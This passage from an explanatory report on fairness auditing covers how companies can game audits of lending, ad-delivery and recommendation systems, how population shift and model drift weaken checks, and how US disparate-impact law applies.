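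- It could show an ad to fewer people in the better-served group without showing it to more people in the other one. Researchers call this levelling down.

The terms do not rule out the first two, but the researchers do not show that Meta used either. They did find signs of the third. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turned on Meta's variance-reduction system. In the 18 pairs that measured race, variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it. However, across all 36 pairs, ads with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached was 12.02% higher. The researchers examined one ad more closely and found that both groups saw less of it in four of six comparisons.

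The variance result is less certain than the reach result. The researchers didn't have Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the ads that had the system on, which made those ads likely to look close to the target. The fall in reach does not depend on this estimate. The researchers also tested an alternative that split each ad's budget between groups. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost advertisers less, so the fall in reach seems to have been avoidable.

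Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, but without the same binding targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled a hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as an employment or credit ad, the share was 55% to 60%, much closer to the 60% to 65% they saw with the system off. The test used one ad, repeated three times, but the improvement was much larger where Meta had a binding target.

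An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checks Meta's compliance. Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, the reviewer receives totals for each ad and recalculates the variance. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer has no access to Meta's internal data, runs no test ads and receives no cost data. The department says that Meta must provide any information needed to verify compliance, and that the court decides disputes about this. Recalculating the variance can confirm Meta's arithmetic, but it cannot show whether Meta's totals are right or how many different people saw the ads.

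### Changing the model after the audit

An auditor who tests a model before launch faces a different risk, because the company could deploy another model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much damage this could do. In their model, the auditor selects up to *B* cases and records the model's decisions on them. The company may then deploy any model that makes the same decisions on those cases.

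Let *N* be the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap in approval rates, and let *s* be the size of the larger group. Verma and colleagues prove that the company can increase the gap by at least

(*N* − *B*)/*s*.

If *B* is greater than *N*, the bound is zero.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the audited model approves 600 from group A and 500 from group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. The company could widen the gap by approving the 400 people it refused from group A and refusing the 500 it approved from group B, so *N* is 900. If the auditor holds 300 of those decisions fixed, the company can still reverse the other 600. Each reversal widens the gap by 0.1 points, so reversing all 600 widens it by 60 points, from 10 to 70.

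This assumes that the auditor picks the most useful 300 cases. A random sample of 300 from the 2,000 people would include only about 135 of the 900, which would allow an increase of 76.5 points. Verma and colleagues also consider an auditor who takes equal numbers from both groups and needs the sample to estimate the gap to within 5 points. The minimum increase is then about 73 points, because the auditor has to include some cases that the company has no reason to change.

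Verma and colleagues say their first bound is exact when the groups are the same size, but that holds only if the company widens the gap in its original direction. Because they measure the size of the gap regardless of which group is ahead, the company could also reverse it by refusing people from group A and approving people from group B. An auditor would have to divide the 300 cases between the two threats, and the gap could then grow by 75 points. The 60-point figure is still correct as a minimum.

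When the groups differ in size, the bound can be far too low. For the hypothetical lender with 16,000 applicants from group A and 4,000 from group B, *N* is 7,680 + 1,720 = 9,400. With 299 audited cases, the formula gives a minimum increase of 57 points. But one reversal changes group B's rate four times as much as group A's, so the lender could widen the gap by about 84 points.

These figures are worst cases. The proof makes four assumptions that favour the company:

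1. It can deploy any pattern of decisions, however strange.
2. It knows which cases the auditor fixed.
3. It only has to repeat its earlier decisions on those cases.
4. Nobody audits it again.

The company also tries to make the gap as large as possible regardless of cost, whereas a real lender would lose money by approving everyone it had refused from one group and turning away good borrowers from the other. Verma and colleagues tested ordinary models on three public datasets, looking for the most biased model that still agreed with the audited cases. The increases in bias were well below the bound. For a simple model trained on COMPAS records, the increase was very small once the audit covered more than about 50 cases. The theorem shows what a single audit cannot rule out, but the experiments suggest that a company limited to simple models could widen the gap much less.

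### Checking live decisions

The theorem no longer applies if the auditor can check the decisions people receive. The company first commits to its model. The auditor then runs that model on all 2,000 cases and finds the 10-point gap. After the company makes and logs its real decisions, the auditor picks 299 at random and compares each with the committed model's output.

If all 299 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 20 decisions (1%) differ from the committed model's. Reversing the decisions for 20 people can change the gap by at most 2 points. To get the same limit from a single audit before launch, the auditor would have to fix at least 880 well-chosen cases.

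This defence of an outcome statistic is itself a rule check, because it tests whether each decision equals the committed model's output. An auditor with the full log could instead calculate the gap from the live decisions, without the model. Somebody would still have to compare individual log entries with loan payments and refusal letters, because the calculated gap would be wrong if the log were false.

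Committing to a model makes it harder for a company to update it for good reasons. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, criticise an earlier method by Yan and Zhang on these grounds. The method prevents manipulation by fixing the model's answers on enough cases to reconstruct almost the whole model, but with high probability this also stops the company from making meaningful changes. Comprehensive audits can take months, so this is a real restriction.

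Ajarra and Basu propose that the company tell the auditor what kinds of model it may switch to. The auditor then looks for models of those kinds that have the same fairness gap as the current one. In a "weak" audit, the auditor only has to find one such model, and in a "strong" audit, all of them. Ajarra and Basu prove that a strong audit is possible for any finite set of models, but not for a set so flexible that its models can match any pattern of answers.

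The company could then update its model without changing the audited gap, although individual applicants might get different decisions. The auditor would still need to confirm that the company had deployed one of the permitted models. Under a rule check, the company would issue a new version of its rule, and the auditor would apply it to later decisions.

### What the auditor knows in advance

Some auditors can only send test cases to a system and read the answers. A company that recognises the test cases can give the auditor different answers from the ones it gives its users. The auditor cannot detect this from the answers alone and needs some independent idea of what honest answers would look like.

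In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied an auditor who has a private set of cases with known correct answers. For a hiring tool, these might be past applicants whose suitability experts have judged. The auditor compares the company's answers with the correct ones and suspects manipulation if the number of mismatches exceeds a limit. To allow for honest mistakes, the researchers based this limit on the error rate of the best model they could train for the task.

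The auditor must keep private which answers it would accept as honest. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows this can always choose a set of answers that the auditor would accept and that also looks fair, provided at least one such set exists. If none existed, the auditor could call the company unfair before asking it anything.

The method works only if fair-looking answers differ from the correct ones. Suppose a company's answers have a 10-point gap between two groups of 500 people. The company can close the gap by changing 50 of the 1,000 answers, or 5%. In the researchers' tests, unmanipulated models already disagreed with the known answers in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, so 50 changes can be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. In the researchers' model, the auditor has no chance of detecting the manipulation if the known answers have no gap between groups.

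The researchers tested the method on employment predictions from census data and on software that recognises features in photographs of celebrities. They found that companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When they increased the number of audit cases from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a company could hide fell to zero in only one of four tests, which involved recognising whether somebody was smiling. Models are very accurate at this task, so the auditor could set a strict limit.

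The researchers assumed that the company receives all the test cases at once and recognises them as an audit. An auditor who sends cases one at a time, disguised as ordinary applications, would be harder to fool.

A precise decision rule is the best prior knowledge an auditor can have. If the auditor knows that the lender must approve everyone below 30% with no recent default, every file has a correct answer and the auditor doesn't need to allow for honest disagreement. All 50 changed answers would count as violations. Publishing the rule would not help the lender game the audit, because only correct answers would pass. An auditor checking an outcome target has no correct answer for each person, since many different sets of approvals produce the same ratio.

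### Scores that relabelling cannot improve

The lender's relabelling removed the 39 refusals from the count. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines the same problem on platforms that recommend posts and videos. A regulator might score each item for harmfulness and require a low average across the platform's recommendations. The platform could then meet the requirement by replacing a harmful post with a reworded version that means the same but scores lower.

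Burnat and Davidson propose that the auditor group equivalent versions in advance and give every version the highest score in its group. In one example, a harmful item scores 0.85 and an equivalent version scores 0.10. Under this rule, both score 0.85, so the platform gains nothing by switching. They prove that this is the lowest scoring that treats all versions in a group equally without reducing any version's original score.

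The remedy also gives the auditor a limit on real harm. If every harmful group has a score of at least *α*, then

share of recommendations that are harmful ≤ average score ÷ *α*.

With an average score of 0.20 and an *α* of 0.85, the harmful share cannot exceed 23.5%.

The remedy was tested on 500 computer-generated catalogues, with a permitted average score of 0.20. The simulated platform chose whichever recommendations benefited it most while still passing the audit. When the auditor scored versions separately, harmful items made up 100% of the platform's recommendations on average. The remedy, which gives each version the highest score in its group, reduced this to 11.6%. Using the group's average score instead reduced it to 26.6%. The platform's benefit fell by 23% under the remedy, so a real platform would have a reason to oppose it.

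Burnat and Davidson also took harmful and harmless phrases from HateCheck, a public test for hate-speech detectors. The harmful share fell from 47.2% to 17.2%. The phrases were real, but the researchers invented the scores and the platform's benefits. They did not test the method on a working platform.

The guarantee also depends on the auditor grouping items correctly. If one harmful item is wrongly in a harmless group, the platform can recommend it as often as it likes. Burnat and Davidson leave other problems open, including sampling error and platforms that lobby regulators over which versions should count as equivalent.

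An auditor could apply the same idea to loans by counting withdrawals and postponed decisions as refusals. Relabelling 39 people would then leave the lender's impact ratio at 0.79. But people who really did change their minds would also count against the lender.

### Disputing a downstream outcome

A downstream outcome is harder to fake than an output statistic because the evidence is mostly outside the deployer's control. The lender cannot edit a credit bureau's records of people's debts. Suppose 20% of group B's 4,000 applicants are over-indebted after five years, and the target is 18%. To meet the target honestly, the lender would have to keep 80 more of these applicants out of serious debt.

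Even so, the lender could influence which applicants are counted. If it traced the applicants itself and lost contact with 98 of the over-indebted ones, the rate among the remaining 3,902 would also be 18%. Somebody other than the lender should therefore do the tracing and report how many people are missing.

An unfavourable result is much easier to dispute. The lender can blame interest rates, or say that the comparison lender was unsuitable or that the difference could be due to chance. Any of these objections may be reasonable.

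A deployer that can choose its comparison after seeing the results has a further advantage. Suppose the lender's system really widens a gap by 2 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.75 points, as in the earlier comparison of two lenders. One estimate has about a 13% chance of showing no widening. If the lender can choose among five equally suitable comparison lenders, the chance that at least one shows no widening is about 35%. The lender could then publish a favourable result without falsifying any data. Fixing the comparison in advance prevents this, but the single estimate would still be imprecise.

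### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Burnat and Davidson's reworded posts are an example, because a low score could indicate harmless content only as long as the platform had no reason to lower the score in other ways.

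The law damages output statistics most. The lender controls both the decisions and most of the labels used to calculate its impact ratio. It can calculate the ratio before the auditor does and stop making changes once it reaches 0.80. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider the gap in selection rates the easiest fairness measure for a company to manipulate, because it does not depend on whether the decisions were right for the people concerned.

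For single decisions, the risk of gaming depends on what the rule is for. If the auditor only wants to know whether the lender obeyed a precise rule, the check measures exactly that, so the lender can improve its result only by obeying. But the 30% condition is also a proxy for the ability to repay. Loan officers and applicants who know the limit have a reason to adjust the recorded income or the loan size, which may make the percentage a worse guide to who can repay.

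Downstream outcomes are the hardest to game because they are closest to what the regulator cares about. A lender that reduces over-indebtedness has achieved the target's purpose. But these outcomes take a long time to appear, and the regulator loses some of this advantage if it relies instead on early indicators such as missed payments, which the lender can improve by offering longer loans.

A regulator that needs results within a year may have to rely on an output statistic. It can still make gaming easier to notice by requiring the lender to publish the ratio with the numbers of applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals in each group. If the lender raised its ratio to 0.80 by refusing 80 people from group A or leaving out 39 refusals from group B, group B's approvals would still be 1,648, and anyone could see that the group had received no additional loans.

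## Which check still works when the population changes?

The lender's impact ratio can also change when nobody is gaming it, because the people who apply may change. This is distribution shift, a change over time in the people or cases a system handles. Recessions, epidemics and the system's own earlier decisions can all cause it. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warned hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic, and its operators temporarily switched it off.

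A population shift can make a check's result wrong, or leave it correct but no longer indicative of what the regulator cares about. In a recession, an auditor can still establish whether the lender obeyed its rule, but the rule may no longer serve its purpose. The impact ratio will probably change, but an auditor can't tell from the ratio who or what caused the change.

### A correct check of an outdated rule

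The rule check still works in a recession, because whether a decision obeyed the rule doesn't depend on who else applied. A clean sample of 299 records still gives the same bound on violations, but only for the period the auditor drew it from.

Even so, the 30% condition can stop identifying people who can afford their loans. Suppose an applicant with an income of 3,000 and repayments of 840 spends 1,500 a month on rent, food and other essentials, which leaves 660. If essentials rise to 1,950, only 210 is left, but the repayments are still 28% of income and the lender must still approve the loan. The 24-month condition can also become less informative. A default during mass layoffs is weaker evidence of how somebody handles debt than a default in an ordinary year, yet the lender must refuse the applicant in either case.

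The lender would have to compare many borrowers' files to discover this. It might find, for example, that the default rate among borrowers with repayments just under 30% had risen from 5% to 12%.

### The lender in a downturn

Suppose a recession reduces the share of higher-income applicants from 70% to 65% in group A and from 55% to 40% in group B. The number of applications stays the same. The lender keeps its rule, which 70% of higher-income applicants and 10% of lower-income applicants still meet.

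| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income applicants | 11,200 | 10,400 | 2,200 | 1,600 |
| Approved among them | 7,840 | 7,280 | 1,540 | 1,120 |
| Lower-income applicants | 4,800 | 5,600 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Approved among them | 480 | 560 | 180 | 240 |
| All approvals | 8,320 | 7,840 | 1,720 | 1,360 |
| Approval rate | 52% | 49% | 43% | 34% |

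The gap grows from 9 points to 15, and the impact ratio falls from 0.83 to 0.69. Group B is now 208 approvals short of the four-fifths benchmark. The 95% interval for the new ratio runs from 0.66 to 0.73, so chance is not a plausible explanation. An auditor who recomputed all 20,000 decisions would still find no rule violations.

### Did the applicants change, or their treatment?

A decomposition can divide the change in the gap into a part due to who applied and a part due to how the lender treated them. The method bears the names of Evelyn Kitagawa, who published a version in 1955, and of Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who each published one in 1973. For each group, the change in the approval rate is

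Σ (change in a band's share × its old approval rate) + Σ (a band's new share × change in its approval rate),

where the sums run over the income bands. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) gives the usual names for the two parts, the composition effect and the structure effect.

For group A, the composition effect is −0.05 × 70% + 0.05 × 10%, or −3 points. For group B, it is −0.15 × 70% + 0.15 × 10%, or −9 points. The structure effect is zero in both groups because the approval rate in each band stayed the same. Changes in who applied therefore account for all 6 points by which the gap widened.

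The decomposition doesn't explain why the applicants changed. Employers may have laid off people in group B first, or a rival lender may have attracted the better-off ones. The lender's own staff may even have discouraged them from applying. All three would show up as a change in the applicant pool's composition. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) notes that these decompositions are not designed to answer a causal question.

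A structure effect above zero doesn't prove that the lender treated anyone differently, either. Suppose the recession also causes more defaults in group B, so only 60% of its higher-income applicants meet the rule. Group B's approval rate then falls to 30%. The formula attributes 9 points of the 13-point fall to composition and 4 to structure, even though the lender followed the same rule. The auditor needs a rule check to learn that the 4 points came from applicants' credit records and not from loan officers departing from the rule.

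The division also depends on the order of the calculation. If the auditor uses the new approval rates for the composition effect and the old shares for the structure effect, the parts become 7.5 and 5.5 points. Some analysts report the 1.5-point difference separately as an interaction, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) does for changes in the labour market.

The order can change the direction of an effect. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, compared the death rates of men and women in 139 overlapping selections of intensive care patients. They calculated each decomposition twice, once with each sex as the reference group. At least one part changed sign in 27 selections with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pretrained model. Most of these reversals could be noise, since only 2 of the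 27 and 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5% level. In one selection, differences in the patients' condition at admission appeared to raise men's death rate by 2.1 points when women were the reference and to lower it by 0.7 points when men were, although the second estimate was not significant. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions. For the lender's original downturn, both versions agree because neither band's approval rate changed.

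Software for identifying causes can fail without warning. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built artificial patient populations in which they knew why the groups differed. Their diagnostic tool identified the right kind of cause in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was responsible, and its output showed no sign of a problem.

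An outcome measure can also miss a change in treatment if a population shift offsets it. Suppose that in a boom the share of group B applicants with higher incomes rises from 55% to 65%, while loan officers begin wrongly refusing some of these higher-income applicants, whose approval rate falls from 70% to 60%. Group B's overall approval rate is then 42.5%, almost the same as before. The impact ratio would not reveal the 260 wrongful refusals, but a rule check would.

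### How soon can a monitor notice?

A change point is the moment when a process starts to behave differently. A monitor can raise a false alarm or react slowly to a real change. Reducing one problem usually makes the other worse.

A common method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds up small pieces of evidence. The lender could use it to watch for the gap growing from 9 points to 15:

1. Start the total at zero.
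2. Each week, calculate the approval gap, subtract 12 points (halfway between 9 and 15) and add the result to the total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level.

With weekly gaps of 10, 17, 14 and 19 points, the total would be 0, 5, 7 and 14. Before the recession the total tends to fall by 3 points a week, so it stays near zero. Afterwards it tends to rise by 3 points a week. Group B has only about 77 applications a week, so chance alone typically moves the weekly gap by about 6 points. A standard approximation then gives these averages:

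| Alarm level | Time between false alarms | Delay after the gap widens by 6 points | Delay after it widens by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 22 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 20 points | 2.4 years | 7 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 30 points | 11 years | 10 weeks | 36 weeks |

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, unlike the betting tests described earlier, which limit the chance of ever raising one. In return, it doesn't let years of earlier evidence against a change offset new evidence when a change begins.

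Other monitors are also slower to detect small changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) tested one that detected 96.2% of partial shifts, but only after a long delay. The paper also notes that the monitor's alarm can sound because a model has become more accurate, so somebody has to check whether the model got better or worse. The lender's CUSUM, by contrast, reacts only to a widening gap.

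The right alarm level depends on the population. Roy and colleagues found that, in artificial data, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on which random set of patients they had generated than on which disease the model predicted. They conclude that a level tuned on one set of patients does not transfer to another. The lender could set its level using its own past applications, but those may be a poor guide after a recession.

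A monitor that pools everybody can miss the lender's downturn. The population stability index (PSI) compares the old share of people in each band, *q*, with the new share, *p*:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*).

By a common convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no important change. The PSI for the two income bands is 0.02 for all applicants and 0.09 for group B alone, so neither value would trigger a review, even though the impact ratio fell by 0.14. The lender could use a stricter limit or monitor more features in each group, but every extra test adds false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found that the PSI produced frequent false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 cases. Correcting for the number of tests removed many of these alarms but often made real changes harder to detect.

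### Fairness measures that do not carry over

Some fairness measures are more stable than the impact ratio. "Equalized odds" requires a lender to approve the same share of each group's repayers (people who would repay) and the same share of each group's defaulters. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies what happens when the proportion of repayers changes by a different amount in each group. It assumes that each group's repayers still resemble its earlier repayers, and that its defaulters still resemble its earlier defaulters.

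Let *π* be the share of a group who would repay, *T* the share of repayers whom the lender approves and *F* the share of defaulters whom it approves. The group's approval rate is

*πT* + (1 − *π*)*F*.

Under their assumption *T* and *F* don't change, so a lender that satisfied equalized odds before the shift still does afterwards. The approval rate changes because *π* does. Here is an example of a lender that uses a model and approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters:

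| | Group A before | Group B before | Group A after | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60% | 60% | 55% | 35% |
| Approval rate | 56% | 56% | 53% | 41% |
| Approved people who repay | 86% | 86% | 83% | 68% |

The impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.77 even though the model and cut-off stay the same. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a better-than-chance model can have equal approval rates across the two groups both before and after such a shift only if the changes in the groups are in a particular ratio. In this example, the share of repayers would have to change by the same number of percentage points in both groups.

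Their assumption would probably fail in the lender's downturn. Some applicants who would still repay might have lower recorded incomes, and the lender would then approve fewer repayers than before. The selective labels problem also limits checks of equalized odds, since the lender sees repayment only for borrowers. Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating the new proportions from applicants' records and resetting each group's cut-off, but that would replace the decision rule.

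In real data, gaps between groups can grow on one measure and narrow on another. Davis and colleagues examined 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on records from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and measured their performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The accuracy gap between men and women grew for all three outcomes. For pneumonia, however, the calibration gap narrowed, because the predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women. Someone monitoring only the calibration gap would have recorded an improvement in fairness, although predictions had not improved for either group.

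Steps taken to make a model fairer may not work at another time or place. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, trained models on records from Boston or Stanford to predict which heart failure patients would die in hospital. They gave smaller racial groups more influence by weighting or copying their records or by generating artificial ones. They then tested the models on 37,008 later hospital stays at Stanford. None of the methods consistently improved how well the models ranked patients within each group. Some raised the share of deaths that a model predicted in certain groups, but this often depended on the cut-off for predicting death. In one case, a gain of up to 3 points disappeared when the researchers chose the cut-off that made the model most accurate on its training data.

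Kumar and Rose also tested an equation that doctors already use for this purpose. It was 93% to 96% accurate but predicted none of the deaths in any racial group. Only about 5% of patients died, so a tool that predicts survival for everyone is right about 95% of the time. The share of deaths the equation predicted was zero in every group, so there was no gap between groups on that measure.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) notes that the usual fairness criteria assume a fixed population, and proposes defining fairness as stability when the mix of groups changes. Another approach is to report the worst result in any population close to the one audited. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) tested this with 10,000 models, each trained on a sample of 1,000 records from a home-equity credit dataset. The worst-case figure was usually higher than the unfairness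 in the full dataset, as a cautious estimate should be. But the auditor must choose in advance how much the population can differ, and a severe recession may change it by more than that.

### When the model changes instead

When an organisation rents a language model, the provider can also change the model while the applicants stay the same. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how quickly such changes make an audit out of date. Models from five providers read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their universities and their names, which indicated gender and origin. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

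By the following September, providers had retired two of the four models audited in 2025, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the audit. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still had the same dated name but behaved differently. In 2025, it offered founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money than other founders, and a year later the difference was 0.37. An advantage of 0.30 for French names over White American ones had disappeared. Together, the nine effects in the audit had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant after the strictest correction.

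All the models favoured founders from elite universities, so that general finding lasted longer than the figures for any one model, but the form of the bias could change. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among funded founders, gave them €30,435 more. With its successor, the gap in funding rates was 33 points and the gap in amounts was €9,403. An auditor who kept measuring only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

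Facchini distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider changes how it runs the same model, from "product drift", in which the provider replaces or withdraws the model. According to Google's changelog for 8 October 2026, for example, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. No provider in the study promised more than six months' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months for their main models but gave three for the ones in the audit. An audit can therefore expire at a time that neither the auditor nor the organisation using the model chooses.

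The paper proposes auditing a provider's successive models for the same bias, recording the model version in every response, and repeating an audit whenever the model changes instead of on a fixed date. Recording the version may not be enough, because the elite-university effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks while the recorded version stayed the same. Facchini repeated each test only once, so this could be ordinary variation between runs. The evidence is also limited because the 2025 responses lack a record of which model produced them, the hypotheses about drift came after the first two rounds of data, and the study covers a single task.

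Rule checks are more vulnerable to this kind of change than outcome monitoring. If a recruiter's rule is "follow the model's recommendation", nobody can replay a 2025 decision after the provider has retired the model. The recruiter can still count how many men and women advance each month, whichever model made the decisions.

### Using an alarm to start a review

A regulator could combine the two checks by letting an outcome alarm trigger a review of the rule without treating earlier decisions as violations. For the lender, this could work as follows:

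1. Before the year begins, the lender publishes its rule, the outcome measure and the alarm level.
2. After an alarm, an independent reviewer confirms the counts and group labels.
3. The reviewer runs a rule check. The lender corrects any decision that broke the rule.
4. The reviewer decomposes the change in the gap, in both orders, and compares the lender with similar ones.
5. The reviewer tests whether the rule still identifies people who can repay, and whether another rule would do so with a smaller gap.
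6. The lender publishes its reasons for keeping or changing the rule. A new version applies only to later applications.

In the downturn, the reviewer finds no violations in step 3 and attributes the wider gap to applicants' incomes in step 4. The review still needs step 5 because a bad rule can be applied correctly to everyone, as with the hospital's use of cost to choose patients for extra care. Step 5 might show that counting rent payments would identify more reliable borrowers in group B. It might also show that most of the 208 extra approvals needed to reach the benchmark would go to people who could not repay in a recession. In that case, the reviewer could recommend keeping the rule even though the lender misses its target.

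People refused before the review have the strongest complaint. If the reviewer finds in December that the rule stopped working in March, everyone refused in between was refused correctly under a bad rule. The lender could invite them to reapply, but some will already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher cost. Judging the earlier refusals by the new rule would help these applicants, but then the lender couldn't tell on the day of a decision whether it had complied.

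Delay makes this worse. With an alarm level of 20 points, detection takes about 7 weeks. If the review takes another 13, about 140 fewer people in group B will get loans over those 20 weeks than at the old approval rate. A level of 10 points would shorten detection by about three weeks but cause more than two false alarms a year, each followed by an unnecessary review. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* warns that engineers who receive too many alerts begin to ignore them or turn them off.

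Davis and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about updating the system automatically, even though it would be faster. Their software recalibrated a model whenever its predictions for the whole population became less reliable. This returned the accuracy gap between men and women almost to its original size for readmission, reduced the gap's growth for deaths and had no detectable effect on it for pneumonia. Recalibration also improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men than for women, which reopened a calibration gap that had narrowed.

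An alarm on the impact ratio will also miss a rule that fails both groups equally. If defaults doubled in groups A and B while approvals stayed the same, the ratio would not change, so the lender needs a separate alarm on defaults.

The lender must also decide whether to keep using the rule during a review. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, researchers and policymakers still have to determine whether and when a change in fairness justifies pausing a medical tool. If the lender stopped lending during the review, it would make about 177 fewer loans a week, including 26 to people in group B.

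## What does the law require, and what has enforcement shown?

If an employer's impact ratio fell to 0.69, as the lender's did in the recession, the ratio could start a legal case in the US but would not by itself mean the employer had broken the law. The court would then examine the hiring practice behind it. Since 2025, the federal government has tried to narrow this use of group figures, while several states have written it into their own laws. New York City makes employers publish the ratio, and the European Union plans to make developers monitor their systems after selling them.

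### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers only employment, so the examples here concern hiring, not lending.

Courts recognise two kinds of violation. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as a police force refusing to hire women. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than others without sufficient justification.

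The Supreme Court recognised the second kind in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read the Act as aimed at the consequences of employment practices as well as employers' motives.

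In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court limited what group figures can prove. Most workers in an Alaskan salmon company's cannery jobs were not white, while most in its other jobs were. The Court held that comparing the two workforces was not enough, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the difference. It also made workers prove that a practice lacked a business justification. Congress reversed that last point in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the requirement to identify a practice. Since then, a case has had three steps, which National Law Review's *Is Disparate Impact Dead?* (2026) sets out:

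1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less impact, which the employer refuses to adopt.

Suppose a recruiter requires three years of experience. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply, 400 men and 280 women meet the requirement, so the impact ratio is 0.70. The difference is 5.7 standard errors, far too large to be explained by chance, so the women meet the first step of their case. The recruiter then shows that experienced staff make fewer mistakes. The women point to a skills test that predicts mistakes equally well and that 380 of the men and 340 of the women would pass. The test's impact ratio is 0.89, and the recruiter loses the case if it refuses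 to switch to it.

The case starts with an output statistic and ends with a choice between two decision rules. Applying the experience requirement without error is not a defence. The court also doesn't need evidence of downstream outcomes, such as what happened to the rejected women afterwards.

The first step can be difficult when the practice is a model with hundreds of inputs. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in 2017 that the test fits data-driven hiring poorly. The 1991 Act helps somewhat because it lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated.

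### The Justice Department's opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) is an opinion dated 9 June from the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. The chair of the EEOC had asked for it. The office concluded that the agency's guidelines, which contain the four-fifths benchmark, are unconstitutional. Its argument runs as follows:

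1. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment, but it does not guarantee equal results.
2. Nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another.
3. If employers can be liable for such effects regardless of their likely intent, they have a reason to watch racial totals and adjust decisions to balance them.
4. Adjusting decisions for that purpose is itself racial discrimination.
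5. The government may not pressure employers to do what the Constitution forbids it to do directly.

The first step resembles Hayek's view that only conduct can be unjust. The office held that impact liability can survive only as a way of detecting practices that probably hide intentional discrimination, and it set three limits.

First, an employer must show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The office presumes that common requirements, such as aptitude tests, background checks and high-school diplomas, are job-related. Second, the person suing must show that the specific practice caused the gap, and must allege supporting facts from the start of the case. Third, any alternative must work equally well, taking its cost and other burdens into account.

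These limits would probably decide the recruiter's case. If the skills test cost $20 per applicant, or $40,000 for all 2,000, the recruiter could reject it as too expensive. The women would then lose, even if the impact ratio were 0.30.

Accounts of the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion differ over which precedents it relies on. National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026) stresses *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the department lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. The Office uses *Ricci* to illustrate the pressure on employers, but it cites four other cases for the three limits: *Griggs*, *Wards Cove*, *Inclusive Communities* (a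 2015 housing case), and *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026).

In *Callais*, a case about voting districts, the Court held that a section of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office applies that reading to employment, although *Callais* did not interpret Title VII.

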